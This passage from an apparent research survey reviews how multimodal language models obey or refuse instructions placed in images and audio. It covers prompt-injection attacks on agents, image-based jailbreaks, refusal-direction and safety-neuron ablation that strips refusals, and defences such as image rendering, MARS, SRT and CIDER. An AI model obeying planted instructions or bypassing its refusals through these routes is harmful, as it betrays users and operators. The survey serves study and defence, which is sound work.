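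All four benchmarks use language models as judges, and the judges' accuracy varies. GPT-4.1 agreed with people on 93.8% of unsafe-response labels in the test by Han and colleagues. In a sample of 50 responses, Aloufi and colleagues' judge agreed with their one human annotator on 96% of comprehension labels but only 68% of safety labels. Their comprehension filter may therefore be more reliable than the safety scores it is meant to improve.

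## Comparing obedience to instructions placed in text, images and audio

Unlike refusals, obedience should depend on where an instruction comes from. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that determines which instruction a model should follow when two conflict. A test of obedience therefore has to record which instruction the model followed, as well as whether its responses matched.

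### Two instructions at once

In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang and colleagues gave six vision-language models 21 pairs of harmless instructions that no single answer could satisfy. One instruction might ask for a sentence about a cat and the other for one about a dog, or one might ask for French and the other for German. Both instructions in a pair had identical framing, and there was no other text.

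The researchers first gave each instruction alone, and all six models followed nearly all of them, whether typed or in an image. In *Text as Images*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that older open models followed instructions in images much less well than typed ones. For the six newer models, trouble reading the image can't explain much of the later results.

Zhang and colleagues then gave both instructions together, one typed and one in an image. Each pair has four arrangements, because either instruction can be typed and either the text or the image can come first. With five repeats, that makes 420 queries per model. Every model followed the typed instruction more often, by a factor of about 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 300 for Kimi-K2.6. Kimi's preference is clear, but its exact ratio is uncertain because a ratio of 300 in 420 queries means it followed the image instruction only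 about once.

Testing the inputs in both orders matters. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) found that the order of the inputs can change which source a model relies on when text contradicts an image or a recording. A tester who always put the typed instruction last could conclude that a model favors text when it actually favors the latest instruction.

Under OpenAI's rules, a model is correct to choose the typed instruction, since words in an image have no authority by default. The single-instruction test is harder to judge, because a user who sends only a picture of an instruction probably wants the model to follow it.

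### Turning untrusted text into a picture

Zhang and colleagues used this preference to build Pictionary, a defence against prompt injection. Before any text from an untrusted source reaches the model, a program draws it as an image, in black letters on white. The user's request and the developer's instructions stay as text. The program doesn't filter or reword anything.

Suppose a user asks a model to summarise an email in which Alex proposes moving lunch from Tuesday to Thursday. A line near the bottom tells AI assistants to write their summaries in French, though a real attacker would ask for something worse, such as a payment. Normally the model receives the request and the email as one run of text, and it may well write the summary in French. With Pictionary, the model receives the request as text and the email as a picture. It can still read that Alex wants to move lunch, but it is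 less likely to follow the instruction to write in French.

An agent, a model that acts by calling software tools, reads many more untrusted texts, including web pages, files and messages. The software around it usually can't identify which ones an attacker could have edited, so Pictionary renders every tool output.

Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on two benchmarks. Their own, DirectInject, combines four document-reading tasks with 14 unwanted actions. An attack succeeds if the model calls the tool for the unwanted action. AgentDojo, an existing benchmark, plants instructions in what an agent reads while it works in simulated banking, travel, office and Slack accounts. An attack there succeeds only if the agent completes the attacker's action with the right details. The researchers tried seven fixed attacks on each combination of task and action, and counted a success if any of them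 worked.

| Model | DirectInject, text (%) | DirectInject, image (%) | AgentDojo, text (%) | AgentDojo, image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.3 | 0.0 | 14.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0 | 0.0 | 29.2 | 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4 | 7.1 | 50.8 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4 | 58.9 | 60.8 | 22.3 |
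| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 64.3 | 32.3 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2 | 55.4 | 83.1 | 41.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0 | 46.4 | 90.0 | 49.2 |

Rendering never raised the attack success rate. On DirectInject, it stopped every fixed attack on the Claude and GPT models, including GPT-5.4 mini, where the rate had been 75.0%. On AgentDojo, it halved the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 83.1% to 41.5%, which is still too high to trust the model with a bank account.

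Copying errors explain a small part of the drop on AgentDojo, where an attack fails if the model gets one digit of an account number wrong. When Zhang and colleagues also counted attempts with wrong details, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate with images rose to 47.7% and GPT-5.4 mini's to 12.3%. The corresponding rates with text were 86.2% and 32.3%.

### Attacks designed for the image version

Fixed attacks can make a defence look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues collected adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind, in three ways. They trained a small model to write attacks, had a language model agent propose and refine others, and hired seven experts who spent 144 hours on the problem. All three methods could target the image version directly. They then pooled the attacks and tried each one on six models, as text and as an image, in AgentDojo's banking tasks. They counted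 a combination of task and action as a success if any attack in the pool worked.

| Model | Text (%) | Image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3 | 31.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0 | 97.8 |

Rendering gave Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite almost no protection, and attacks still worked on 44 of 45 combinations. It also did little to protect the two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The paper reports 45 combinations for every model, but the rates for the Claude and GPT models fit counts out of 42. If the total was 42, the number of combinations on which attacks worked fell from 6 to 5 for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 8 to 7 for GPT-5.5.

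Claude Haiku 4.5 benefited most, but its starting rate partly reflects a change the researchers made to the test. With AgentDojo's default instructions, the attacks on it never worked, often because it asked for clarification before moving money, so the researchers told it that it had enough information to act.

Adaptive attacks also succeeded on DirectInject in some cases where the fixed attacks had scored zero. Using only the two automated methods, they reached success rates of 17.8% on GPT-5.4 mini and 10.7% on Claude Haiku 4.5 with images.

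An attacker may need little effort to narrow the gap between obedience to text and image instructions. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) let an attacker try up to eight ready-made versions of each instruction. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap for instructions to add something to the answer shrank from 37 points to 3. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's gaps shrank similarly for two of the three kinds of instruction tested, but GPT-5-nano's remained large throughout.

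Protection also depends on what the planted instruction asks for. Liu and colleagues' main test used 191 documents and six models. When the instruction was to add something to the answer, Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed 73.8% of the time if the instruction was in text and 5.0% if it was in an image. When the instruction was to replace the answer with a fixed phrase, those rates rose to 98.7% and 78.0%. The other five models almost never replaced their answers when the instruction was in an image, so a single average would hide Qwen's weakness.

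### The cost of reading everything as an image

Rendering text as an image can make a model worse at its assigned task, especially when the task depends on exact characters. Zhang and colleagues gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes real software bugs, and showed them every tool output as an image. Kimi-K2.6 still solved 65%, but GPT-5.4 mini fell from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 66% to 57%.

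With only 100 tasks, chance could account for part of those drops, but individual edits also failed more often. To change a line of code, an agent has to quote the existing line exactly, so even a missing underscore makes the edit fail. The share of Claude Haiku 4.5's edits that failed because the quoted code didn't match rose from 0.8% to 37.4%. Kimi's rose from 3.8% to 14.5%, but an agent can retry a failed edit, which may be why its final score held up.

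In customer service conversations, where wording matters less, success fell by only 0.9 to 2.1 points. Rendering text as images raised the cost of running the models by 26% to 55% across the two sets of tasks, because an image usually uses more tokens than the text it replaces.

Giving a model a document as images instead of text may lower its scores more on questions that draw on several parts of the document than on simple ones. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B scored about the same with text and images on ordinary questions. On questions that needed two separate passages, its score for overlap with the reference answer fell from 59.2 with text to 36.7 with images. Three of the other five models scored no lower with images on these questions.

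### Reading an instruction without obeying it

A model can't obey an instruction it can't read, so low obedience alone doesn't show that a model resists planted instructions. Liu and colleagues therefore tested reading separately, asking models to copy out the planted instruction in one run and to answer the user's question in another. Where the image instruction was to add something to the answer, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite copied 91.1% of the instructions but obeyed only 37.8%. GPT-5-nano copied about half and obeyed none.

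They also ran text recognition software on the page images and gave Qwen3-VL-8B the uncorrected transcripts. On matched documents, Qwen obeyed 71.0% of the planted instructions in the original text, 41.8% in the transcripts, which contained recognition errors, and 1.1% in the images. Poor legibility does not easily explain the low rate for images, because the transcripts contained only what the software recovered from the same pages.

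When the user's typed message allowed the model to follow the document's instructions, Gemini obeyed all of them, in both text and images. With the same page but a message prohibiting this, it obeyed few of the instructions in images. GPT-5-nano also obeyed more instructions with permission, but still far fewer in images than in text.

Legibility still has some effect. Increasing the type size from 20 to 32 pixels raised Qwen's obedience to one kind of image instruction by more than 25 points. An operator could make images safer by making their text harder to read, but the model would then also miss some of the document's useful content.

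### The same test with speech

If moving an instruction out of the typed input weakens it, converting it to speech should work as well as converting it to an image. Zhang and colleagues repeated the DirectInject test with the untrusted documents converted to synthetic speech and supplied without a transcript. Attacks on GPT-Audio-Mini succeeded 27.3% of the time with text and 1.3% with speech. For Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the rates were 50.5% and 15.8%.

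These rates are not comparable with the image rates in the first table. They appear to be calculated over 392 individual attempts, while the image rates are the share of combinations for which at least one of seven attempts worked.

Qwen's text figures need another correction because its API blocked one of the seven attacks (56 of the 392 attempts) before it reached the model. If these were counted as failures, the attack success rate among the attempts that reached the model was about 59%. The blocking probably also explains why Qwen seemed to do its real task better with speech (93.4%) than with text (82.1%). Without the blocked attempts, the text score would be about 96%.

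Text also has an advantage when the conflict is about facts. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026), when a written source contradicted a recording, Gemini followed the written source 16.6% of the time and GPT-4o 23.2%. When a transcript replaced the recording, so that both sources were text, the rates fell to 1.6% and 0.9%. Gemini understood the recordings slightly better than the transcripts, so poor audio comprehension doesn't explain its higher rate with recordings.

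### Did instruction tuning cause the difference?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to instruction tuning that relied mostly on text. In one of two tests of this explanation, they compared four open models on DirectInject before and after tuning.

| Model | Text, before (%) | Text, after (%) | Image, before (%) | Image, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9.5 | 26.2 | 0.0 | 11.9 |
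| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4 | 69.0 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 14.3 | 90.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 50.0 | 57.1 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

Instruction tuning raised obedience to planted text more than obedience to planted images in all four models. For Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-1B, nearly the whole gap between text and images appeared during tuning. But InternVL3.5-38B already had a gap of 48 points before tuning, which added only about 5. Tuning can therefore enlarge the gap, but pretraining must also be able to create one. The comparison is only a correlation, because developers change many things between the two versions of a model.

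The second test is more direct because the researchers controlled the training. They fine-tuned Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen-3.5-4B and Qwen3-Omni-30B on 12,379 examples of ordinary instructions rendered as images and paired with good typed answers. None of the examples contained attacks, yet the models became 13 to 19 points more likely to obey injections in images. The researchers left the image encoder unchanged, so the language layers must have learned to treat the same image vectors differently.

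This shows that harmless training can erode the protection, but it doesn't show that the protection came from a lack of such training. Fine-tuning on any instructions might make a model more obedient in general. To rule that out, Zhang and colleagues would need to fine-tune the same models on the same instructions in text form, and also measure obedience to text afterwards. They acknowledge that they did neither.

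Training models to follow instructions in images doesn't necessarily make attacks more successful. Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026), in *Seeing Through Conflicts*, trained models on typed developer instructions paired with user requests in images. In half the examples, the two conflicted and the model was rewarded for following the developer. They then tested jailbreaks that split a harmful request between text and an image. These succeeded 27.0% of the time on Qwen3-VL-4B with only a safety prompt, and 7.4% after the training. They succeeded 22.6% of the time on a version trained only on image requests without conflicts, so most of the improvement came from examples where the model had to follow the developer instead of the image.

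### Weaker refusal and weaker obedience

Placing instructions in images can make models less likely to obey them but also less likely to refuse harmful ones, so images can hinder injections and still help jailbreaks. In *Beyond Words*, for instance, Derner and Batistič found that models refused harmful prompts less often when the prompts were in images.

Moving a harmful request from text to an image can make a model less likely to treat it as an instruction but more likely to carry it out, if the model also refuses less often. Let *a* be the chance that the model treats the words as an instruction to act on, and *r* the chance that it then refuses because the action is harmful. The attack succeeds with probability *a*(1 − *r*). Suppose a user types a harmful request, with *a* = 1 and *r* = 0.95, so it succeeds 5% of the time. The user then puts the request in an image and types a message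 asking the model to follow it. If *a* falls to 0.8 and *r* to 0.75, the request succeeds 20% of the time.

Now suppose that a stranger's document contains a harmless instruction, so *r* = 0 in both forms. *a* might be 0.8 when the instruction is text, but 0.2 when it is an image that nobody asks the model to follow and that competes with a typed request. The success rate then falls from 80% to 20%. Changing the modality weakened obedience in both cases, but it helped the first attacker because it also weakened refusal.

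Many jailbreaks fall between these cases because they surround a harmful request with instructions that the model also has to obey. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, gave four models 1,000 such prompts, both as typed text and as images of text in various font sizes. On GPT-4o, typed prompts succeeded 35.6% of the time and images at the most effective font size succeeded 7.7% of the time. The corresponding rates were 46.6% and 21.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 85.0% and 75.5% for Mistral-Large-3, and 48.9% and 48.2% for Qwen3-VL-4B.

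Qwen's near-equal jailbreak success rates could mean that images changed neither obedience nor refusal, or that they weakened both by amounts that cancelled out. A tester can't tell which from those rates alone. An audit therefore needs to measure obedience with harmless instructions that compete with another request, and refusal with harmful requests that have no framing.

### Why screenshots and scans gain no protection

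Pictionary works only when untrusted content arrives as text that the operator can convert to an image. It doesn't apply to screenshots, scanned contracts or photographs of signs, which are already images. Converting these to text would probably increase obedience to any instructions they contain, because Qwen obeyed the transcripts much more often than the pages they came from.

Attackers can also do more with an image than write instructions in a plain font. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) controlled only a single image and got commercial models, including GPT-5.5, to make unwanted tool calls in at least 47% of attempts. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested five agents that operate phones from screenshots and found all five vulnerable to instructions in content posted by other users. How realistic the planted content looked did not predict whether it worked, so checking for odd-looking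 screens is unlikely to be enough.

The gap may also shrink in agents that operate a computer from screenshots. These agents have to learn to act on what they see, and Zhang and colleagues expect such training to have the same effect as their fine-tuning.

### What the direction of a disagreement means

Before scoring a disagreement, an auditor needs to decide what the model should have done with each version. If a document contains an instruction that nobody authorised, the model should ignore it in both text and image form. When the results differ, the model has usually obeyed only the text version, and that is the failure. Ignoring the image version is correct, but the adaptive attacks and the fine-tuning show that this behaviour is fragile.

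Obeying only the image version would be more surprising, since all the models in the conflict test leaned towards text. The auditor should first repeat the trial and then check whether the image contains anything besides the words. If the pattern continues across many images that contain only the words, the model's training is a likely cause, especially if it included acting on screenshots.

If the user has asked the model to follow instructions in an image, the model fails when it ignores them. Refusals also need to be measured separately, because a model that refuses a harmful request only when it is typed has a safety gap for images, even if it resists every prompt injection placed in them.

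A high consistency score cannot replace these judgements. In the pooled attacks, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was far more consistent than Claude Haiku 4.5, because attacks worked on it almost every time in both forms.

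## Tracing why text and other inputs lead to different behaviour inside the model

When a model's behaviour changes with the modality, its responses alone don't show where the difference arose. The model may have failed to register something in the image or recording, or it may have registered it but not used it. To find out which, researchers examine the vectors the model computes while producing a response. This requires access to the model's weights, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models, mostly small ones.

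### What internal measurements can prove

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which updates a vector, called a hidden state, at every position in the sequence. The simplest way to compare modalities inside the model is to give it the same content in two of them and measure how similar the hidden states are. A common measure is cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. High similarity shows that the model represents the two versions alike at that layer, but later layers could still use them differently.

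Researchers can also compare inputs using a refusal direction, which they compute by averaging the hidden states for requests the model refuses and subtracting the average for requests it accepts. The resulting vector points from acceptance towards refusal, so an input's position along it roughly indicates how close the model is to refusing. To test whether the direction affects behaviour, researchers have to add or remove it and see whether refusals change.

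The effect of removing the refusal direction varies greatly between models. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026), removing it turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in one model and none in another. The study also found that the direction was linked to refusal in general, not specifically to harm. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) reviews related findings, including directions that predicted a behaviour but didn't affect it when researchers intervened on them.

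Researchers can also overwrite individual neurons, which are single numbers within a layer. If this reduces refusals but overwriting comparable neurons does not, the chosen neurons help cause refusal. This is stronger evidence than similarity, but it applies only to the neurons and inputs tested. Other neurons may also compensate for the overwritten ones and hide their importance.

### Similar representations and consistent answers

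In many models, the vectors for images and text lie in separate regions even when their meanings match, a separation called the embedding modality gap. Liang and colleagues first described it in 2022 in the image classifier CLIP. They attributed it to how the two halves of the network are initialised and to a training objective that keeps the vectors apart. A behavioural modality gap is a difference in how the model responds to different kinds of input, and either gap could exist without the other.

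Van Sprang and colleagues tested whether models with similar hidden states for text and images also give more consistent answers. They ran the open models from REST on 1,000 items from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Each item had a photograph, an image of the written label and the typed label. They averaged the hidden states over each input's tokens and checked how often the typed label most similar to an image was the correct one. Models that matched more items correctly also tended to give more consistent answers on REST.

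This correlation is weak evidence about cause. REST has only 11 open models, and the more capable ones may be better at both matching and answering. The matching score also doesn't measure the embedding modality gap directly. A model could match every photograph to the right word while all its image vectors stayed far from all its text vectors, as long as the right word's vector was the nearest. Van Sprang and colleagues leave the cause open and suggest training models to have more similar representations across modalities, then checking whether consistency improves.

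### Speech that aligns with text but leads to different answers

Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, tested whether similar representations are enough for speech and text to produce the same behaviour. They gave four open speech models the same questions in typed and spoken form and compared the hidden states using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each version, CKA makes a table of how similar every position in the question is to every other position, then takes the cosine similarity of the two tables after subtracting averages. A constant offset between speech and text therefore doesn't lower the score.

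The researchers also measured the answer margin at each layer, which is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer. If these probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 at a given layer, the margin is 0.4.

In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, the spoken and typed versions of a question became similar in the middle layers, but their answer margins differed in the late layers. On reasoning questions from BIG-Bench Hard, Qwen2.5-Omni got 72.7% right with text and 59.9% with speech. In a separate run, it got 233 questions right only with text, and on these the text margin averaged 0.135 higher over the last six layers. On the 107 it got right only with speech, the speech margin was 0.230 higher.

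This result follows partly from how Hsu and colleagues sorted the questions, because the final margin largely determines the answer. The useful finding is that the difference appears after the representations have become similar.

Mishearing doesn't explain most of the errors. A separate speech recogniser correctly transcribed 123 of 178 questions that Qwen2.5-Omni got right with text but wrong with speech. The loss was also concentrated in one task, where the model must follow a chain of claims about who is lying. Accuracy there fell from 89.6% with text to 52.0% with speech, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. On navigation questions, accuracy was 58.0% with both text and speech.

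Hsu and colleagues then intervened on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each position draws on the others. In the late layers, Qwen2.5-Omni spread its attention over far more tokens for speech than for text. Concentrating it on fewer speech tokens made the model favour one answer more strongly, whether or not that answer was correct. Diffuse attention therefore weakens the model's preference for one answer, but the experiment doesn't show that it causes wrong answers.

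A simpler change, playing the recording 1.2 times faster, corrected 61 of the 178 errors. But overall accuracy on 1,000 questions rose by only 2.2 points, so the faster speech must also have caused at least 39 new errors.

Results from the other models show that alignment poorly predicts the size of the behavioural gap. Qwen2-Audio's spoken and typed representations were only weakly aligned. It scored 43 points lower with speech than with typed text on general knowledge questions, but only 2 points lower on BIG-Bench Hard. A small gap may just mean that a model does badly in both modalities.

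Making speech and text representations more similar can make answers worse. In an exploratory test, Hsu and colleagues adjusted Qwen2.5-Omni's speech vectors to have the same means and standard deviations as its text vectors. Accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 62.3% to 46.8% when they made the adjustment at the input layer, and to 61.2% at the last layer. This shows that removing a statistical difference between modalities is not enough to make a model reason equally well in both. The adjustment was crude, though, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from training.

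### Neurons that support refusal

In Li and colleagues' VISAFE-EVAL tests, models refused written requests more often than harmful pictures. The team also searched ten models for neurons that cause refusal, once using typed harmful requests and once using harmful pictures with a neutral instruction.

The researchers replaced a neuron's value with its average over harmless inputs, because setting it to zero could disrupt the model in ways unrelated to safety. To reduce the risk of finding neurons by chance, they measured the effect over 250 harmful requests and compared it with the effects of 300 control neurons. With 500 candidates and a 5% threshold, about 25 neurons would pass by chance even if none mattered, so they used a procedure that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. They repeated the search three times to find backup neurons that became active only after the first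 set was disabled.

The search found 48 to 130 text safety neurons per model, with an average of 88, or less than 0.01% of all neurons. Disabling them lowered refusal rates by 9 to 33 percentage points on new requests from the same sources and by 2 to 21 points on requests from a different source. On the typed harmful requests in VISAFE-EVAL, the drop averaged 43 points, ranging from 8 for Qwen3.5-9B to 87 for Qwen3-VL-2B. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested, so general damage does not explain the drop in refusals.

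In some models, these neurons may affect how a refusal is worded more than whether the model refuses. Li and colleagues searched for them by looking for a drop in the probability that a response would begin with a standard refusal phrase. When they disabled the neurons in Qwen3.5-9B, refusals as judged by GPT-4o fell only 9% as much as standard refusal phrases did. The two drops were much closer in most of the other models.

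For harmful pictures, the search found only 0 to 9 neurons per model. Disabling them often lowered refusals of pictures from the sources used in the search, but had no consistent effect on other pictures. Disabling the text safety neurons lowered refusals of harmful pictures by 20 points on average. The models therefore seem to refuse pictures partly through the same neurons they use for text.

Li and colleagues also removed directions that separate harmful inputs from harmless ones. Removing more than 5 made little further difference for text, but the effect for images kept growing up to 50. They conclude that text safety occupies about 5 directions and visual safety at least 50. In the four models where they could measure both, removing 50 directions instead of 5 lowered refusals by a further 1 to 5 points for text and 9 to 35 points for images.

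This contrast is less clear than it sounds. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing 5 text directions lowered refusals by only 5 points, so those directions can't account for most of its text refusals. For images, removing 5 directions lowered refusals by 33 points and removing 50 lowered them by 53. But removing random directions also lowered them, by 11 and 25 points respectively. Subtracting this leaves 22 and 28 points, an increase of 6 points instead of 20. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that images may need more directions for reasons unrelated to safety. The neuron results are better evidence that refusal depends mainly on text.

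### Registering a mismatch without acting on it

A model can also represent a problem internally but respond as if it weren't there. The VoxSafeBench results already suggested this, since Qwen3-Omni recognised most children's voices but rarely responded more cautiously. In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in hidden states.

One study tested models with multiple-choice questions about 500 film clips with sound. Half the questions contained one false detail, such as calling a man's maroon shirt blue. The answer choices always let the model say that a visual or audio detail in the question was incorrect.

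Seven of the eight open models chose the correct option for at most 16.2% of the false visual details and 6.6% of the false audio details. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it for 94.0% of the visual details and 48.6% of the audio details, but it answered only about half of the accurate questions correctly, partly because it also rejected true details.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's hidden states whether a question contained a false detail. The probes were up to 86% accurate for visual details, excluding one model whose near-perfect results the researchers considered uninformative. However, some of the answers could be predicted from the wording of the questions, since a classifier that used only the text was 73.4% accurate for visual details and 71.4% for audio.

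The researchers removed the information that text alone could predict and retrained the probes. Their accuracy was then 77% to 81% for visual details but only 65% to 70% for audio. Always guessing "accurate" would be right 67% of the time, because two-thirds of the questions were accurate. The models therefore seem to register many visual mismatches that their answers don't reflect, but there is little evidence that they do so for audio.

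Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the internal signal was useful by using a probe to raise the scores of the options for rejecting a false detail. On average across the eight open models, correct rejections rose from about 11% to 54%, while accuracy on questions without a false detail fell from about 65% to 52%. When that loss was limited to 3 points, the average of the two rates still rose by 9.9 points. The probe had access to the question's wording as well as the clip, so some of the gain may have come from the wording.

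A model can respond to dangerous content in an image without treating it as a safety concern. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 unsafe responses from Qwen3-VL-8B to harmless-looking text paired with an image that made the request dangerous. In 37% of them, the model seemed not to notice the danger in the image. In the other 63%, it responded to the relevant content, such as a gun, but did not treat it as a safety concern.

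Xiao and colleagues suggest that the model gives too little attention to harmful parts of images. Harmful words received 16.23% of the attention on text, while harmful parts of images received 2.98% of the attention on images. These shares are hard to compare because an image usually has many more tokens than a short request, so each part of the image would get a smaller share even if the model treated words and image parts equally.

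### Using text refusals to make image responses safer

If a model reliably refuses harmful text, developers may be able to use the same internal mechanism for images. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) does this with MARS, a method that calculates a refusal direction from text requests and uses it to push the hidden states for unsafe images towards refusal, without further training.

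The main difficulty is a constant offset between modalities. In Gemma 3, for instance, adding any image moved the hidden states towards refusal, whether or not the image was safe. To correct this, D'Incà and colleagues gave each model 128 images of random colours and averaged the hidden states. They then subtracted this average, μ, from the hidden state h for a new image. If d is the refusal direction with length 1, the rule is:

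h becomes h + r·d if (h − μ)·d > 0, and otherwise stays the same

The size of the push, r, is the distance from the corrected hidden state to the average for refused text or the average for accepted text, whichever is nearer. Suppose a safe photo scores 4 along the refusal direction, a harmful photo scores 7 and the coloured images average 5. Without the correction, both photos have positive scores, which seem to indicate refusal. Subtracting 5 gives −1 for the safe photo and 2 for the harmful one, so MARS changes only the response to the harmful photo.

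The table shows how often models refused to caption unsafe and safe images, and how well they did on MMMU, a set of exam questions with images. Before the change, none of them refused more than 0.5% of the safe images.

| Model | Unsafe images refused, before (%) | Unsafe, with MARS (%) | Safe images refused, with MARS (%) | MMMU, before (%) | MMMU, with MARS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 | 43.3 | 1.3 | 39.8 | 39.8 |
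| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 | 68.1 | 7.3 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2 | 70.4 | 10.3 | 51.3 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 | 78.5 | 2.2 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 | 51.1 | 0.6 | 50.8 | 38.2 |

Without the correction for the offset, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images and InternVL3.5 refused 63.9%. MARS also increased refusals of harmful requests on video, from 28.8% to 88.2% for Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% for InternVL3.5.

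MARS adds almost no running time, but it can make a model less capable. Qwen3.5's MMMU score fell by 12.6 points, a serious loss that D'Incà and colleagues describe as modest over-refusal. The refusal rates are also based on standard phrases such as "I'm sorry", and refusing to caption an unsafe image isn't always the best response. But on a separate set of jailbreaks, a safety classifier judged 82.1% of Gemma 3's responses safe with MARS, up from 37.4%, so MARS does more than make the model produce refusal phrases.

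In safety-awareness representation transfer (SRT), Xiao and colleagues compute a direction by taking the model's average hidden state for harmful text that it refused and subtracting its average for dangerous combinations of text and images that it failed to refuse. They take this direction from a layer just before those that most strongly affect refusal, hoping to make the model assess the risk instead of refusing automatically. Without changing the model itself, they then train the direction to keep its effect on dangerous inputs while changing responses to harmless ones as little as possible.

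SIUO pairs texts and images that are harmless individually but dangerous together. On this set, SRT lowered unsafe responses from 46.7% to 19.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 68.9% to 23.4% for Gemma 3 12B. The share of Qwen's responses that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so SRT did more than make the model refuse. But on a harder set with harmless text and unsafe images, attacks on Qwen still succeeded 64.5% of the time, down from 92.5%.

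Unlike MARS, SRT needs examples of harmful image-text pairs. Xiao and colleagues used 300, along with 217 harmless examples, and trained for about 30 minutes on four data-centre GPUs. General ability changed little. Qwen's score on MM-Vet, a test of image understanding, rose from 64.4 to 65.0, but the harmless training examples also came from MM-Vet. On two fairer tests, Qwen's scores fell slightly, from 2,390 to 2,389 and from 95.1 to 94.0.

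MARS and SRT are hard to rank. Both groups tested Qwen3-VL-8B on MM-SafetyBench, where MARS raised refusals from 46.3% to 85.3% and SRT lowered the attack success rate from 43.1% to 23.1%, but these measures aren't directly comparable. MARS is more practical for a developer without harmful images to train on, while SRT has better evidence of keeping responses helpful.

### Explaining missed harm and failed reasoning

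When a model misses harm in an image, the most likely explanation is a weak link between what it detects and what makes it refuse. MARS uses the model's hidden states to decide when to intervene, and it made Qwen3-VL refuse most unsafe images but very few safe ones. The hidden states must therefore already have distinguished many of the unsafe images from the safe ones. Text-centred instruction tuning could explain the weak link, but none of these experiments tested that. Poor perception still matters in some cases, such as the 37% of failures in which Qwen seemed not to detect the danger.

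Reasoning failures need a different explanation, since pushing a model towards refusal can't correct its answer to a logic puzzle. On spoken questions, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o seem to fail when their late layers turn similar speech and text representations into answers, while in Qwen2-Audio the representations are poorly aligned. For text in images, REST's correlation can't distinguish between these possibilities. Measuring answer margins layer by layer on REST's questions would help tell them apart.

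An auditor without access to the weights can still tell some of these failures apart by asking the model about the danger in a separate run, as Han and colleagues did for wearable assistants. If the model explains the danger correctly but still helps with the harmful request, better image recognition is unlikely to fix the problem.

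## Detecting manipulation by comparing the content of the inputs

An operator can screen an image or recording before the model answers, without access to the model's hidden states. One check compares the image with the typed question that came with it, on the theory that an image unrelated to the question may be there for another purpose. Another compares the image with a cleaned copy of itself, because cleaning should barely change an ordinary photo but may remove something an attacker added. For audio, the operator can compare the recording with its transcript.

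A recording and its transcript should contain the same words, like matched inputs in an audit. An image and its accompanying question have different content, so there is no general rule for how closely they should agree.

### CIDER: comparing an image with a cleaned copy

In many 2024 attacks on vision-language models, the attacker optimised an image's pixels, often changing them too slightly for people to notice, to make the model more likely to comply with a harmful request. *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) introduced CIDER, a detector for these optimised images.

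CIDER is based on the hypothesis that optimising an attack image puts some of the harmful request's meaning into it. A test of this hypothesis paired 40 harmful queries with five attack images and five ordinary photos, and measured the cosine similarity between their vectors. The attack images were almost always closer to a given query than the photos were, but similarity varied so much between queries that no single cut-off separated the two groups. CIDER therefore measures how much the similarity changes when the image is cleaned.

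It first calculates the similarity between the typed query and the original image. A denoiser then cleans the image in 350 small steps, and CIDER recalculates the similarity after every 50. It flags the image if, at any of these seven checks,

cos(query, original image) − cos(query, cleaned image) > τ

where τ is a fixed threshold. Suppose an attack image's similarity to the query falls from 0.24 to 0.19 with cleaning, while a photo's falls from 0.20 to 0.19. If τ is 0.03, CIDER flags only the attack image, which lost 0.05.

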